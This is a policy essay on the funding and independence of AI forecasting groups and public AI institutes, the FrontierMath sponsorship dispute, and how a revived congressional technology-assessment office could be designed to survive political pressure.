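The best evidence comes from comparing the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) with OTA in 1995, but the two differed in more than how much members of Congress needed their work. CBO dealt with the budget, which the new majority had come to Washington to cut.

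Between about 2013 and 2025, political support for the Office of Net Assessment changed much more than the way it worked. In about 2013, influential Republicans in Congress defended it against even a change of boss. In 2025, a senior Republican senator was demanding its closure, and its best-known defender was a Democrat in the minority.

Differences between Congress and European parliaments complicate any lesson from Europe. A British or German government normally has a majority in parliament, whereas a president may not have one in Congress. Advice to legislators is therefore less likely to defeat the government's plans in Britain or Germany, which gives the government less reason to attack the advisers. However, Vary Coates and Thecla Fabian suggested in an early comparison, cited by Ledgerwood, that parliamentary systems could frustrate attempts to set up such offices. Britain and Germany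 did set them up. Denmark also has a parliamentary system but closed its public body, so the system cannot be the whole explanation.

It is also hard to tell whether demand for a body's work makes it secure or results from its security, since an office with a secure future can hire better people and get to know its users. At POST, the demand seems to have come first. But POST and TAB have not faced anything like the attacks on CBO, and a later Parliament could reverse Parliament's 2000 decision about POST.

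## Who pays for AI foresight today, and what could a public body add?

Donations funded Britain's POST for four years before Parliament took over its costs. AI foresight (forecasts and assessments of what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what effects) still depends heavily on donors, though they give far more than POST's donors did.

### The main private producers

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, publishes statistics on AI models, chips and data centres and tests what models can do. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists the donations of $70,000 or more that it has received. Those with a stated amount total about $50 million since 2022, and more than 95 percent of that came from Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. A single general grant in October 2026 was worth $22.7 million, more than OTA's whole budget in 1995, although prices have roughly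 doubled since then and the grant may have to last several years.

Epoch also works for companies whose models it measures, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and for investment firms and governments. It seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and it promises to disclose industry sponsorship and any data access a sponsor gets. It does not lobby or recommend policies, though it will point out a policy's consequences, such as how many developers a proposed rule would cover.

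Epoch invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that it would then have more money in the futures where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives an organisation that measures AI progress a small financial interest in investors believing in that progress.

METR, the source of the 3.6-month doubling figure, has stricter funding rules. It has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Its donors include several large foundations, traders at the firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. It does accept a lot of free model use from the companies it evaluates, which has financial value to METR because it uses the models for engineering as well as for tests.

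METR depends on the companies even more for access. In its early pilot projects, its staff worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what they found. In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR therefore asked people not to describe the projects as audits of GPT-4 or Claude. The terms have improved since. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and could read the models' written reasoning. The companies had no editorial control over the report, but each decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, so the public may not have seen all the evidence for METR's conclusions.

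The AI Futures Project is a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. According to a fundraising page from the AI Futures Project (2025), the website drew about a million visitors, and the group had run about 35 exercises in which participants act out a crisis. By September 2025 it had raised $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors. It says its money comes mainly from that fund and one major individual donor, whom it does not name. Unlike Epoch, it recommends policies, and its later scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* illustrates its advice to the US government. Readers who dislike the advice may start to distrust the forecasts. OTA tried to avoid this problem by offering options.

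The Forecasting Research Institute studies forecasting and collects other people's predictions. Open Philanthropy gave it two grants in February 2025, together worth $10.08 million over three years (*Forecasting Research Institute*), and also gave it $1.07 million for a panel of AI experts (*Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*). For three years the institute will ask these experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) how likely various developments are. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast.

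Outside readers caught a mistake in those first results, and the institute corrected its report. In one question, panellists guessed what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios, and the institute had presented their answers as the probability of each scenario. But someone who expects a quarter of the panel to choose rapid progress might personally think it very unlikely.

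The AI companies know more than any of these groups, because they can test a model months before anyone outside sees it. They usually publish some results when they release the model, but each company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. An outsider who wants to repeat a test on an unreleased model needs the company's permission.

Refusing company money does not remove every financial link to the AI industry, because some large donors also have a financial interest in AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplies most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main source of Coefficient Giving's. Both men invested in Anthropic in 2021, as did Eric Schmidt, whose Schmidt Sciences has supported Epoch and METR. METR's ban on donations, as stated, covers companies' employees but not their investors. None of this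 is evidence that a donor has distorted a finding, and these donors have also spent heavily on research into AI's dangers.

### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024, Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch kept nearly all of them secret so that models could not learn the answers in training. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about a quarter of them. OpenAI's role in funding the benchmark became public only after this announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

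A month later, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, set out the objections. Contributors had signed non-disclosure agreements and avoided even emailing about the problems, but many did not know that an AI company was paying. The post also reported, secondhand, that OpenAI had the problems and the answers.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under the post that this was largely true. OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, but had promised verbally not to train on them. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

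Several readers thought the promise did not address the main concern. Even without training on the problems, OpenAI could test dozens of experimental models on them and keep whatever raised the score, which its rivals could not do. Some contributors may also have taken part to help warn the world about dangerous AI, and would have refused to help one company improve its models.

Epoch AI then gave a fuller account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch was also finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

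Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who was paying. The formal statement says the contract only stopped Epoch from publicly disclosing OpenAI's role without permission, and that Epoch could tell contributors an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both can be true, but the second account makes Epoch look worse, because it means Epoch could have told every contributor the most important fact from the start.

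Besiroglu also described the held-back problems as an existing safeguard, but Epoch's lead mathematician said Epoch was still developing them. OpenAI had therefore announced its score before anyone could check it on problems the company had not seen. The mathematician believed the score was honest but said Epoch could not vouch for it yet. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored only about 10 percent. That version differed from the one OpenAI had tested, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

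Epoch has since kept its promise to be more open, at least for this benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI paid for the work and has exclusive access to part of it. The same page reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, or 42 percent, because of errors. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's money caused the errors, and a benchmark with no company sponsor could have had just as many.

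### The public institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and neither institute still has that name.

Britain's institute began under a Conservative government. Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and focused its work on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, leaving out bias and free speech. Ministers have kept increasing its funding since then. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an extra £120 million in October.

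The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to a minister and not to Parliament. On 29 November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to warn that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). They also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

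Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and said he would publish it that afternoon. Expert warnings rarely get such a quick hearing. But Burnham wants an international agreement on AI in 2027, and the letter helped him make his case, so his response is weak evidence that the institute could publish something that embarrassed him.

The institute also has to stay on good terms with the companies because they give it access to their models voluntarily. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as delicate at a time of growing calls for regulation. If it began to act like a regulator without a regulator's powers, a company could stop sharing its models.

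The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, has fared much worse. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president's preferred term for AI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's and less than half of Epoch's October grant.

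In April 2026 the center got a new director, who left within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Since then the head of the center's parent agency has been acting director. The center also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

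Some people think working closely with the White House could bring the center more influence and money. It would also make it easier for the president's advisers to withhold a finding that an AI company disliked. The arrangement is uncertain because the only sources for it are two unnamed people, but the reports are definitely missing.

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the center in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make the center harder for a secretary to abolish, but Congress could still decline to appropriate money for it, as it did with OTA.

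Two international panels review research instead of testing models. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which came out of a summit Britain held in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the large group of experts who write it, and the British institute provides staff to organise the work. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. They summarise the evidence on what AI can do, its risks and ways to reduce them, but do not recommend policies.

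The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel is to produce a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The United States voted against appointing the members in February 2026, which will make it easier for an American administration to ignore them. Neither panel can compel a company to hand over evidence.

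### The case for private funding

A private group can start work the week someone notices a problem, because it needs no request from a committee chairman and no federal contract. That speed is a big advantage when AI models change so much within months.

METR can also pay more than a public body can. It judges, among other things, the companies' own arguments that their models are safe, and these arguments increasingly depend on details of how the companies trained the models. Barnes, METR's founder, explains that METR needs people who might otherwise work at the companies, so it has to compete with them on pay. Government salary scales make that difficult for a public body, though the British institute has hired some researchers from leading companies.

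The best argument for private AI foresight groups may be their independence from politicians. Elections don't decide who runs METR, and the White House has no authority to delay Epoch's publications. If one group closed, the others, which use different methods, would continue and could still catch each other's mistakes.

Private donors have also paid for the kind of early warning that OTA's founders wanted but politicians seldom requested. The AI Futures Project wrote a scenario about advanced AI, and Epoch began tracking the resources behind AI, without waiting for a committee chairman to take an interest or for a bill.

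### The case for public funding

One argument for public funding concerns who chooses the questions. The foundation that provides most of Epoch's money also funds the Forecasting Research Institute. It listed its grant for the expert panel under potential risks from advanced AI, and its larger grants to the institute pay partly for research on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. These subjects are important, but a legislator whose district is losing call-centre jobs cannot make a foundation study those losses instead. Voters have even less say, because they cannot remove a donor whose priorities they dislike.

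Elected politicians have to defend their choices of what to study in public, and their opponents get a turn to choose, whereas a foundation can change its interests in a single board meeting without explaining itself to anyone. Politicians are still often poor judges of what to study, and the complaints about Edward Kennedy in 1977 show how they can misuse the power to choose.

A public body can also have the legal power to obtain information, as OTA did. No donor can give METR that power, so it has to ask companies to cooperate. The companies agreed to its 2026 tests, but the company with the most to hide would have the most reason to refuse. The European Union has gone further than Britain or the United States in creating such powers. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from companies that make general-purpose AI models and evaluate the models itself.

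The government also already holds some evidence. Tax and payroll records could show which workers lose income after their employers adopt AI, and intelligence agencies may know things about foreign AI projects that no charity could lawfully learn.

Public expertise would help legislators, who now hear mostly from industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) quotes Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, saying Congress must "dramatically increase" its base knowledge to legislate meaningfully. The federation has a cause to promote, but Liccardo was describing his own institution.

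### What depends on money and what depends on rules

In both cases, the source of the money mattered less than it appears to. The dispute over FrontierMath started with a company's money, but it grew because Epoch accepted a contract that restricted disclosure and then didn't tell contributors even what the contract allowed. OpenAI could have paid for the same problems with little dispute if Epoch had announced the sponsorship on the first day and had a finished set of held-back problems ready.

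Government funding can lead to secrecy too. Epoch prefers to publish its work, but makes exceptions when it advises governments on sensitive topics. The American center, which is publicly funded, has stopped publishing.

A publicly funded body can still depend on AI companies. The British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The lab's scientists will presumably need to judge how much those models could help someone make a biological weapon.

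| Organisation | Money | Who could stop its work or hold back a finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | a $22.7 million grant in October 2026, other donations, contracts | its main donor, or a client whose contract allows secrecy |
| METR | many donors, no AI companies | the companies, by refusing access or consent to disclose evidence |
| AI Futures Project | about $4.5 million raised in 2025 | one fund and one major donor |
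| Forecasting Research Institute | $10.08 million over three years, plus the grant for its expert panel | its main donor |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | roughly $80 million a year | ministers, or the companies, by refusing access |
| The US center | $10 million a year | the Commerce Department, or Congress through the budget |

The source of the money directly determines who can end the work by withdrawing funding, how much the staff can earn and, to a large extent, which subjects get studied first. The number of funders also matters. Epoch would be in serious trouble if Coefficient Giving lost interest, just as OTA was when Congress did. METR could lose any one of its donors with less harm.

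Public and private organisations could adopt the same rules on disclosure, control over publication and conflicts of interest. A government could copy METR's ban on company donations, and a foundation could promise its grantees five years of funding whatever they publish. But only a law can create a legal right of access to company records, and legislators would be unlikely to give that right to a private charity.

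### Gaps that a public body could fill

The largest gap is the lack of a body with both a legal right to the companies' evidence and control over what it tells the public. The companies' own staff see everything but work for the companies. METR sees a good deal and writes its own conclusions, but needs permission to reveal the evidence. The US center might see more, but now says little publicly. A public body with both powers could report, for example, how much of a company's research AI now does, without waiting for the company to volunteer the figure.

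There is also a gap in research on how AI affects jobs. Epoch measures what models can do and the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts about economic effects, but neither can use government records to find out what happened to particular workers. Britain plans to spend £10 million a year, close to the American center's entire budget, on studying how AI will change jobs and industry.

Nobody has the regular task of giving legislators policy options on AI. A committee deciding who should pay when an AI agent causes damage, for example, would need the case for and against several answers. Epoch avoids recommendations, while the AI Futures Project makes its own. GAO's science team offers options in some of its assessments, but much of its AI work is auditing.

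A public body could also repeat other people's measurements. Donors tend to prefer new work, and checking hundreds of old mathematics problems for errors earns little praise. Epoch checked its own mathematics benchmark, but not until a year and a half after it had become a standard measure of AI progress. If governments are going to base laws on such measurements, they should probably pay someone other than the benchmark's developer to check them sooner.

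The Federation of American Scientists describes a draft bill that AI companies' lobbyists have been offering to Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The decision would therefore depend on someone estimating that risk before the model's release. The company would have most of the evidence and a strong reason to keep the estimate low, so the government would need its own experts to check it.

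## What would a public AI foresight body need to survive political pressure?

On 29 October 2026, five House members introduced H.R. 10946, which would give Congress its own technical experts again by reopening the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as the Congressional Office of Technology. Reopening it would be fairly easy because the founding law still stands and Congress only has to provide money, but keeping it open would be harder. Any body that forecasts AI honestly will sooner or later tell a majority in Congress, or an industry with hundreds of lobbyists, something unwelcome, and by then it will need enough supporters to get through the next budget.

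Most proposed protections respond to something that went wrong at OTA. Each has a drawback, and some conflict with others.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard found that advice affects decisions only when it is salient, credible and legitimate. Advice is salient if it bears on a choice the reader faces and arrives in time, credible if the reader trusts its facts and methods, and legitimate if people on different sides think the process treated them fairly. In a 2003 paper, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes in its essay about demand, the group added that most attempts to raise one of these qualities lower the others.

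OTA's history has several examples.

| What OTA did | What it gained | What it lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| put opponents on panels and sent drafts to dozens of reviewers | credibility and legitimacy | salience, because studies took longer |
| published Ashton Carter's missile-defence paper before a hearing, without a panel | salience | legitimacy |
| offered options instead of recommendations | legitimacy | salience for members who wanted an answer |
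| let board members place their aides on the staff | salience for those members | credibility and legitimacy |

The federation's essay concludes that OTA earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience. "Never" is too strong, since the committee that asked about the polygraph got a timely answer to its question. But OTA's work was salient to only a few senior legislators, and few of the others had a reason to defend it.

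The trade-off also does not always hold. When Russell Peterson stopped board members from placing aides in the office, he made its work more credible and more legitimate, and only the senators with aides there lost much. A new body should first adopt reforms like that, which require little sacrifice. Reforms that lengthen review do more harm with AI than they used to, because a finding about what models can do becomes less useful with every month of delay.

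### A split board that does not hire

Splitting a board's seats evenly between the parties stops either one from running the body alone, but OTA's board was still vulnerable in two ways. In 1977 an energetic senator had great influence over it despite the even split, and in 1995 the Speaker left the House seats empty.

The known remedy for the first problem is to have the board choose the director and approve long studies, while the director chooses the staff and the panels. Peterson's version of this arrangement depended on the board's goodwill, so a new law should specify it.

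Empty board seats are harder to prevent. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2022), an earlier version of the current bill, would have had the majority and minority leaders of each chamber appoint the office's board members jointly. That would have stopped a Speaker from picking the other party's representatives, but a Speaker who wanted no board could still have refused to agree on names. It would be safer to let each leader fill their own party's seats, and to give any seat still vacant after two months to a senior member of a science committee.

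A rival design has no board. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, has drafted two bills on technical advice for legislators. One, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, much like the one a 2019 panel recommended. The Speaker and the president pro tempore of the Senate would choose the adviser for a five-year term from six candidates, three from the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and three from the science team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Either chamber could dismiss the adviser by passing a resolution.

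Without a board, the office would have no board seats to leave empty and no board members placing their aides on its staff. But a party that controlled both chambers could choose the adviser without the other party's agreement, and a majority in either chamber could remove an adviser whose findings it disliked. Either chamber can also dismiss the director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) by majority vote. CBO has lasted, but it is protected by committees' need for its estimates to pass their bills. A new office without that protection would be safer if dismissal needed votes from both parties.

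An evenly split board can also deadlock. If six members of one party vote against a study of, say, AI companies' liability for accidents, the study cannot go ahead. The director should therefore be able to start a limited number of studies each year without the board's approval.

### Requests from ordinary members

Only committee chairmen, OTA's board and its director could request a study. House Republicans were in the minority for nearly all of OTA's existence, so those not on the board needed a Democratic chairman's help to request one. This probably helps explain why few of them fought for OTA in 1995.

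Under the 2022 bill, any member of Congress could have requested a study. The board would have reviewed the requests and could have given priority to the most important ones. The staff would have carried out equal numbers of studies for each party, as far as practical, and the office would have told members whose requests failed how it had decided. The board would also have held an annual meeting where any member could propose subjects.

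The CRS and Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) both serve ordinary members, and both have lasted. This is encouraging, but they also differ from OTA in other ways.

If each of the 535 members of Congress asked for one study every two years, the board would receive about 270 requests a year. OTA started about 20 new projects a year at its peak, so a new office of the same size would have to refuse more than nine in ten. Each refusal would annoy a member who might otherwise have supported the office.

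Members will also ask for studies to support what they already think, as Marjorie Holt accused Edward Kennedy of doing over saccharin, so the director needs the right to reword a question before work begins. A member who wants proof that AI is destroying jobs in the district would get a study of what is happening to those jobs.

### Answers in two weeks

The right to ask is much more useful if the office can offer something smaller than a full study. H.R. 10946 would require the office to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). The 2022 version had no deadline, but it would have let staff give briefings and help draft bills without going to the board, as long as they relied on existing research and their own expertise.

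Two weeks is fast enough even for AI, because at the doubling rate METR reported, the length of the tasks models can complete grows by only about 9 percent in that time.

But two weeks is too short to convene a panel, and Carter's paper showed what can happen when staff skip the panel on a contested subject. The 2022 bill's limit to existing research is therefore a good one. If a panel has already reviewed a long study of AI and cyberattacks, the staff can use it to answer a dozen quick questions, adding the latest test results. The staff could also publish each answer after a few days, so that members of both parties would see the same text and outsiders could correct it.

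Quick requests tend to crowd out long studies. Harold Brown, who chaired OTA's advisory council, was already complaining in 1975 about committees that wanted literature searches. The director would need to reserve part of the staff, perhaps half, for long studies. Otherwise the office would become a second Congressional Research Service and eventually run out of reviewed work to draw on.

### Money that is hard to cut off

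Congress closed OTA by leaving it out of a yearly spending law. An agency that depends on yearly funding can be closed the first time its defenders lose a budget vote.

| Arrangement | How Congress could end the money | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yearly appropriation | leave the agency out of the next spending law | every budget is a chance to close it |
| multi-year fund | pass a law to take the money back, or wait for it to run out | Congress has less control between renewals |
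| endowment | pass a law to seize it, if the law allows that | a very large sum at the start, and little reason to serve legislators |
| place inside a larger agency | cut the larger agency, or let its head move the money | the unit suffers from disputes that have nothing to do with it |

Under a multi-year fund, opponents who wanted to take the money back would have to pass a law through both chambers and get the president's signature, or override a veto. This helps, but a determined majority can still do it. Congress used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead, partly to protect it from politics. In July 2025 Congress took back the $1.1 billion it had promised for the following two years, and the corporation soon began to shut down.

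The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's other draft, described in *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would write GAO's science team into law for ten years and make horizon scanning one of its legal duties, which no agency has now. It would also appropriate $13.4 million a year over that period, according to the commission's summary. If the final text does appropriate the money, rather than merely authorise later Congresses to provide it, the team would have some income that did not depend on each year's vote. But $13.4 million shared among the 175 people GAO projected for 2025 is about $77,000 each, well below a scientist's pay and overheads, so the team would still need much of its funding from GAO's yearly budget.

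House appropriators have proposed cutting that budget two years in a row. In 2025 they proposed cutting GAO by $396.5 million, about half, which put an estimated 2,200 jobs at risk, according to CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*. GAO officials warned that they might have to stop technology assessment. The cut evidently did not become law, because the same committee's 2026 proposal for a 25 percent reduction implies that GAO still had about $810 million. Still, a technology assessment unit is not very secure if it might be closed because of a dispute that isn't about its work.

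An endowment would remove the yearly vote on funding, but an institute that spends 4 percent of its endowment each year needs $500 million to support a $20 million annual budget. None of the three bills drafted in 2026 would create an endowment. If the trustees invested in a broad fund of American shares, the institute would also have a conflict of interest, because any such fund now holds a lot of AI stock. Government bonds would avoid that conflict but would probably earn less.

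A fund lasting five or six years looks like the best compromise. Two of the closures, those of OTA and the Danish Board of Technology, came within a year of a change of power, when the new majority had hardly used the body. With a six-year fund, a new majority would usually have time to ask the body a few questions before voting on its future. An expiry date would also force a review, as it did at POST.

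### People who would miss it

CBO is protected because the rules of Congress require its estimates. A similar rule for AI might require a short technical note with every bill that regulates AI models. The staff would explain which models the bill covers and whether anyone can measure what it refers to. For the draft that AI companies' lobbyists have been offering, the staff would have to say whether anyone can reliably estimate, before a model's release, its risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

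A majority that wanted to close the body would then also have to change its own procedures. But the House often waives its rules, and notes that could defeat a bill would attract the kind of attacks CBO gets. AI forecasts are also harder to write than budget estimates, because budget staff can start from existing tax and spending records. Weak notes on every bill would be worse than good notes on ten, so the rule should probably start with the most important bills.

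Users outside Congress can help protect the body if legislators hear from them. The Danish board's admirers across Europe could not save its grant. Better allies would be a state legislature that relied on the body's reports when writing its own AI laws, a union that used its figures on jobs, or a hospital that consulted it when deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system, because members of Congress meet people from these groups at home. The staff might start choosing subjects to please their allies, which is one reason for politicians to keep some control over the list of studies.

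### Company records, but no power to regulate

AI companies know the most about the newest models, and METR can publish their private evidence only with their consent. A public body could have a legal right to that evidence. OTA's founding law already lets the board issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence, and the 2022 bill would have kept that power. A revived board of twelve would need seven votes to subpoena an AI company, so at least one member of each party would have to agree.

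A subpoena is poorly suited to routine work because a company can fight it in court for months. It would be better to require the largest developers by law to report regularly on facts such as the results of their safety tests and how much of their research is done by AI. Companies could correct errors and ask the staff to leave out trade secrets, but they could not veto conclusions. The Tech CONNECT draft includes none of this. It would require federal agencies to answer the adviser's questions but would place no duty on companies.

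The companies would probably lobby hard against any such duty. A body that held their secrets would also need expensive security, and its staff could discuss less of their work in public. Secrecy made the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment harder to defend.

A body with these powers should not be able to fine companies or block their products. Daddario's committee had to give companies the same assurance about OTA. A company that expects its answers to lead to a penalty will have lawyers write them. The drawback is that the staff might find a serious danger and be able only to report it. The law should at least require them to tell the responsible agency immediately.

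There is little evidence that withholding regulatory power protects a foresight body. OTA had no such power and Congress still closed it, and politicians attack CBO although it regulates nobody. Leaving out regulatory power would probably do more to help the bill pass than to help the body survive.

### Does insulation weaken democratic control?

Voters in 1994 elected a House majority that had promised to cut Congress's spending on itself. It is fair to ask why an earlier Congress should have been able to keep an agency open against that majority's wishes. Policy analysts also cannot avoid value judgements, as Richard Sclove points out, so protecting them from politicians gives unelected people some power over policy.

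Whether protecting a foresight body from political pressure weakens democratic control depends on which decisions the rules protect. Elected politicians should choose most of the questions, set the budget and decide what to do about the findings. They lose little legitimate power if they can't pick the analyst or hold back a report. A report that the majority can't suppress also strengthens democratic control, because the opposition and voters can use it to judge the majority.

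The risk of uncorrected bias is another argument for funding that expires after several years rather than permanent insulation. Some former employees thought OTA's reports leaned towards federal action, and an endowed OTA could have kept that slant for decades with nobody able to correct it. Complete insulation might also have made the slant worse. If Bruce Bimber's explanation of OTA's neutrality is right, a body with nothing to fear from either party would lose a reason to be fair to both.

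### The bill of October 2026

Mark Takano, who has been trying to revive OTA since 2016, is the lead sponsor of H.R. 10946. He introduced it with three other Democrats, Sean Casten, Bill Foster and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. In *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), published by Beyer's office, Casten says he is confident in his ability to evaluate energy technologies but cannot claim the same expertise in cybersecurity or gene drives. Will quotes a press release in which Obernolte made what is probably the best argument for winning over other Republicans, that better advice would help Congress write laws "without unnecessarily hindering innovation".

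The office would answer questions within two weeks and report on trends in science and technology "of national importance". It would coordinate with GAO and the CRS to avoid repeating their work. Both political parties would help govern it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*.

Scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups could join the staff for up to a year. This would bring in people who had recently worked on the newest AI models and would not accept a government salary for long. But they would leave before an 18-month study was finished, and an engineer returning to an AI company would have a reason not to annoy it. At the least, staff on leave from an employer should not work on anything that affects it.

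The bill specifies no funding. When Will wrote on 2 November, the most recent request was for $6 million. On 19 November a group of organisations and individuals asked the leaders of both parties in both chambers for $20 million, in a letter published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026). The signers disagree about how to govern technology. They include the heads of the Federation of American Scientists and the Foundation for American Innovation, and a scholar at the conservative American Enterprise Institute. That breadth is useful, but the signers are mostly policy experts in Washington, not constituents whose calls worry a member of Congress.

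According to the letter, OTA's last full budget was worth $48 million in today's money. If costs per person have risen with prices, $20 million would pay for about 80 people, compared with 190 when OTA closed. If every legislator asked one question a month, the staff would have to answer more than 6,000 a year. That is about 80 for each employee, including managers, and would leave little time for other work.

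The signers want Congress to fund OTA under its existing statute without waiting for H.R. 10946, possibly in the spending law due in December 2026, and to update the statute in parallel. This is the quickest route, but it would bring back the old rules on who may order studies and who appoints the board. Those rules would remain until Congress passed the reforms, which might not happen before another hostile Speaker took office.

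The most immediate obstacle is time. There was no sign of a committee vote on H.R. 10946 by early December, and the bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

Support has also been mostly Democratic, and it has shrunk. The 2019 House bill had fifty Democratic co-sponsors and one Republican, Elise Stefanik of New York, according to CSRL (2026). The next two versions had 31 and then 11 co-sponsors, all Democrats. In the Senate, the Republican Thom Tillis joined the Democrat Ben Ray Luján on an earlier companion bill (Office of Sen. Ben Ray Luján, *Luján, Tillis, Takano Introduce Legislation to Modernize Technology Access and Knowledge*), but Tillis is retiring, so Obernolte's support matters a good deal.

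The main argument against Takano's bill will probably be that it duplicates the work of existing agencies, as it was in 1995 and 2004. That argument is more convincing now that GAO has a large science team. The coalition replies that GAO and the CRS have the wrong culture and mission for the job. The biotechnology commission's draft for GAO gives legislators who don't want another agency an alternative to vote for, although the commission did not write it to block the bill.

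### Three designs in 1995

In the summer of 1995, a cost-cutting majority and a hostile Speaker would have severely tested any advisory body. We can imagine three other bodies in OTA's place, each doing similar work for about $22 million a year.

A separate office with the reforms in Takano's bills would have had a better chance of surviving than OTA had. The new Republicans took their seats in January and voted in June, so none of them could have received a full study by then, but they could have received several two-week answers. The House voted to continue OTA's work even without their help, and five senators could have changed the result in the Senate. But the office would still have had its own line in the yearly spending bill, and Republicans could still have closed it and said they had given up a whole agency. If the House and Senate negotiators had dropped it, few members would have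 held up the whole bill to save it. An office under a single adviser, as in the Tech CONNECT draft, would have been weaker, because the House could have dismissed the adviser in January without the Senate's agreement.

A unit inside GAO would probably have survived the summer. The House plan cut GAO's budget by about an eighth, and the same cut to OTA's $22 million would have been less than $3 million. But the head of GAO would have decided how to share out the cuts. Committees depended on GAO's audits, some of which the law required, so technology assessment would have been easier to cut, and early warning the easiest part of it. Congress would not have voted on those choices, and few members would have noticed them. A law like the Tech FUTURES draft would have made the unit harder to eliminate, but its budget could still have been cut to the guaranteed sum.

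An endowed institute would have been the hardest to close. At 4 percent a year, it would have needed an endowment of $550 million to provide $22 million annually. The Congress that founded OTA gave it $2 million for its first year, so it would almost certainly have refused to fund the endowment. If it had, Republicans would have needed a new law to seize the money, and President Clinton could have vetoed that law. The institute would have kept its staff, but committee chairmen would have had no power to order a study, and the staff would have had little reason to seek their support. After a few years, it might have become another think tank whose reports congressional offices did not read.

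| Design | What the majority of 1995 would have had to do | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| separate office | leave it out of the yearly bill | a close vote, then probably closure in the private negotiations |
| unit inside GAO | nothing beyond its general cut to GAO | survival, with fewer staff and less early warning |
| endowed institute | pass a law to seize the money, over a likely veto | survival, with little influence |

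A separate office with a six-year fund might have done better than any of these. If Congress had renewed the fund in 1992, closing the office in 1995 would have required a law to take the money back, which Clinton could have vetoed. Republicans might still have closed it by attaching the cut to a bill he badly wanted. Otherwise, the next vote would have come in 1998, when the federal budget was back in surplus and the members who joined Congress in 1995 had been able to use the office for three years.
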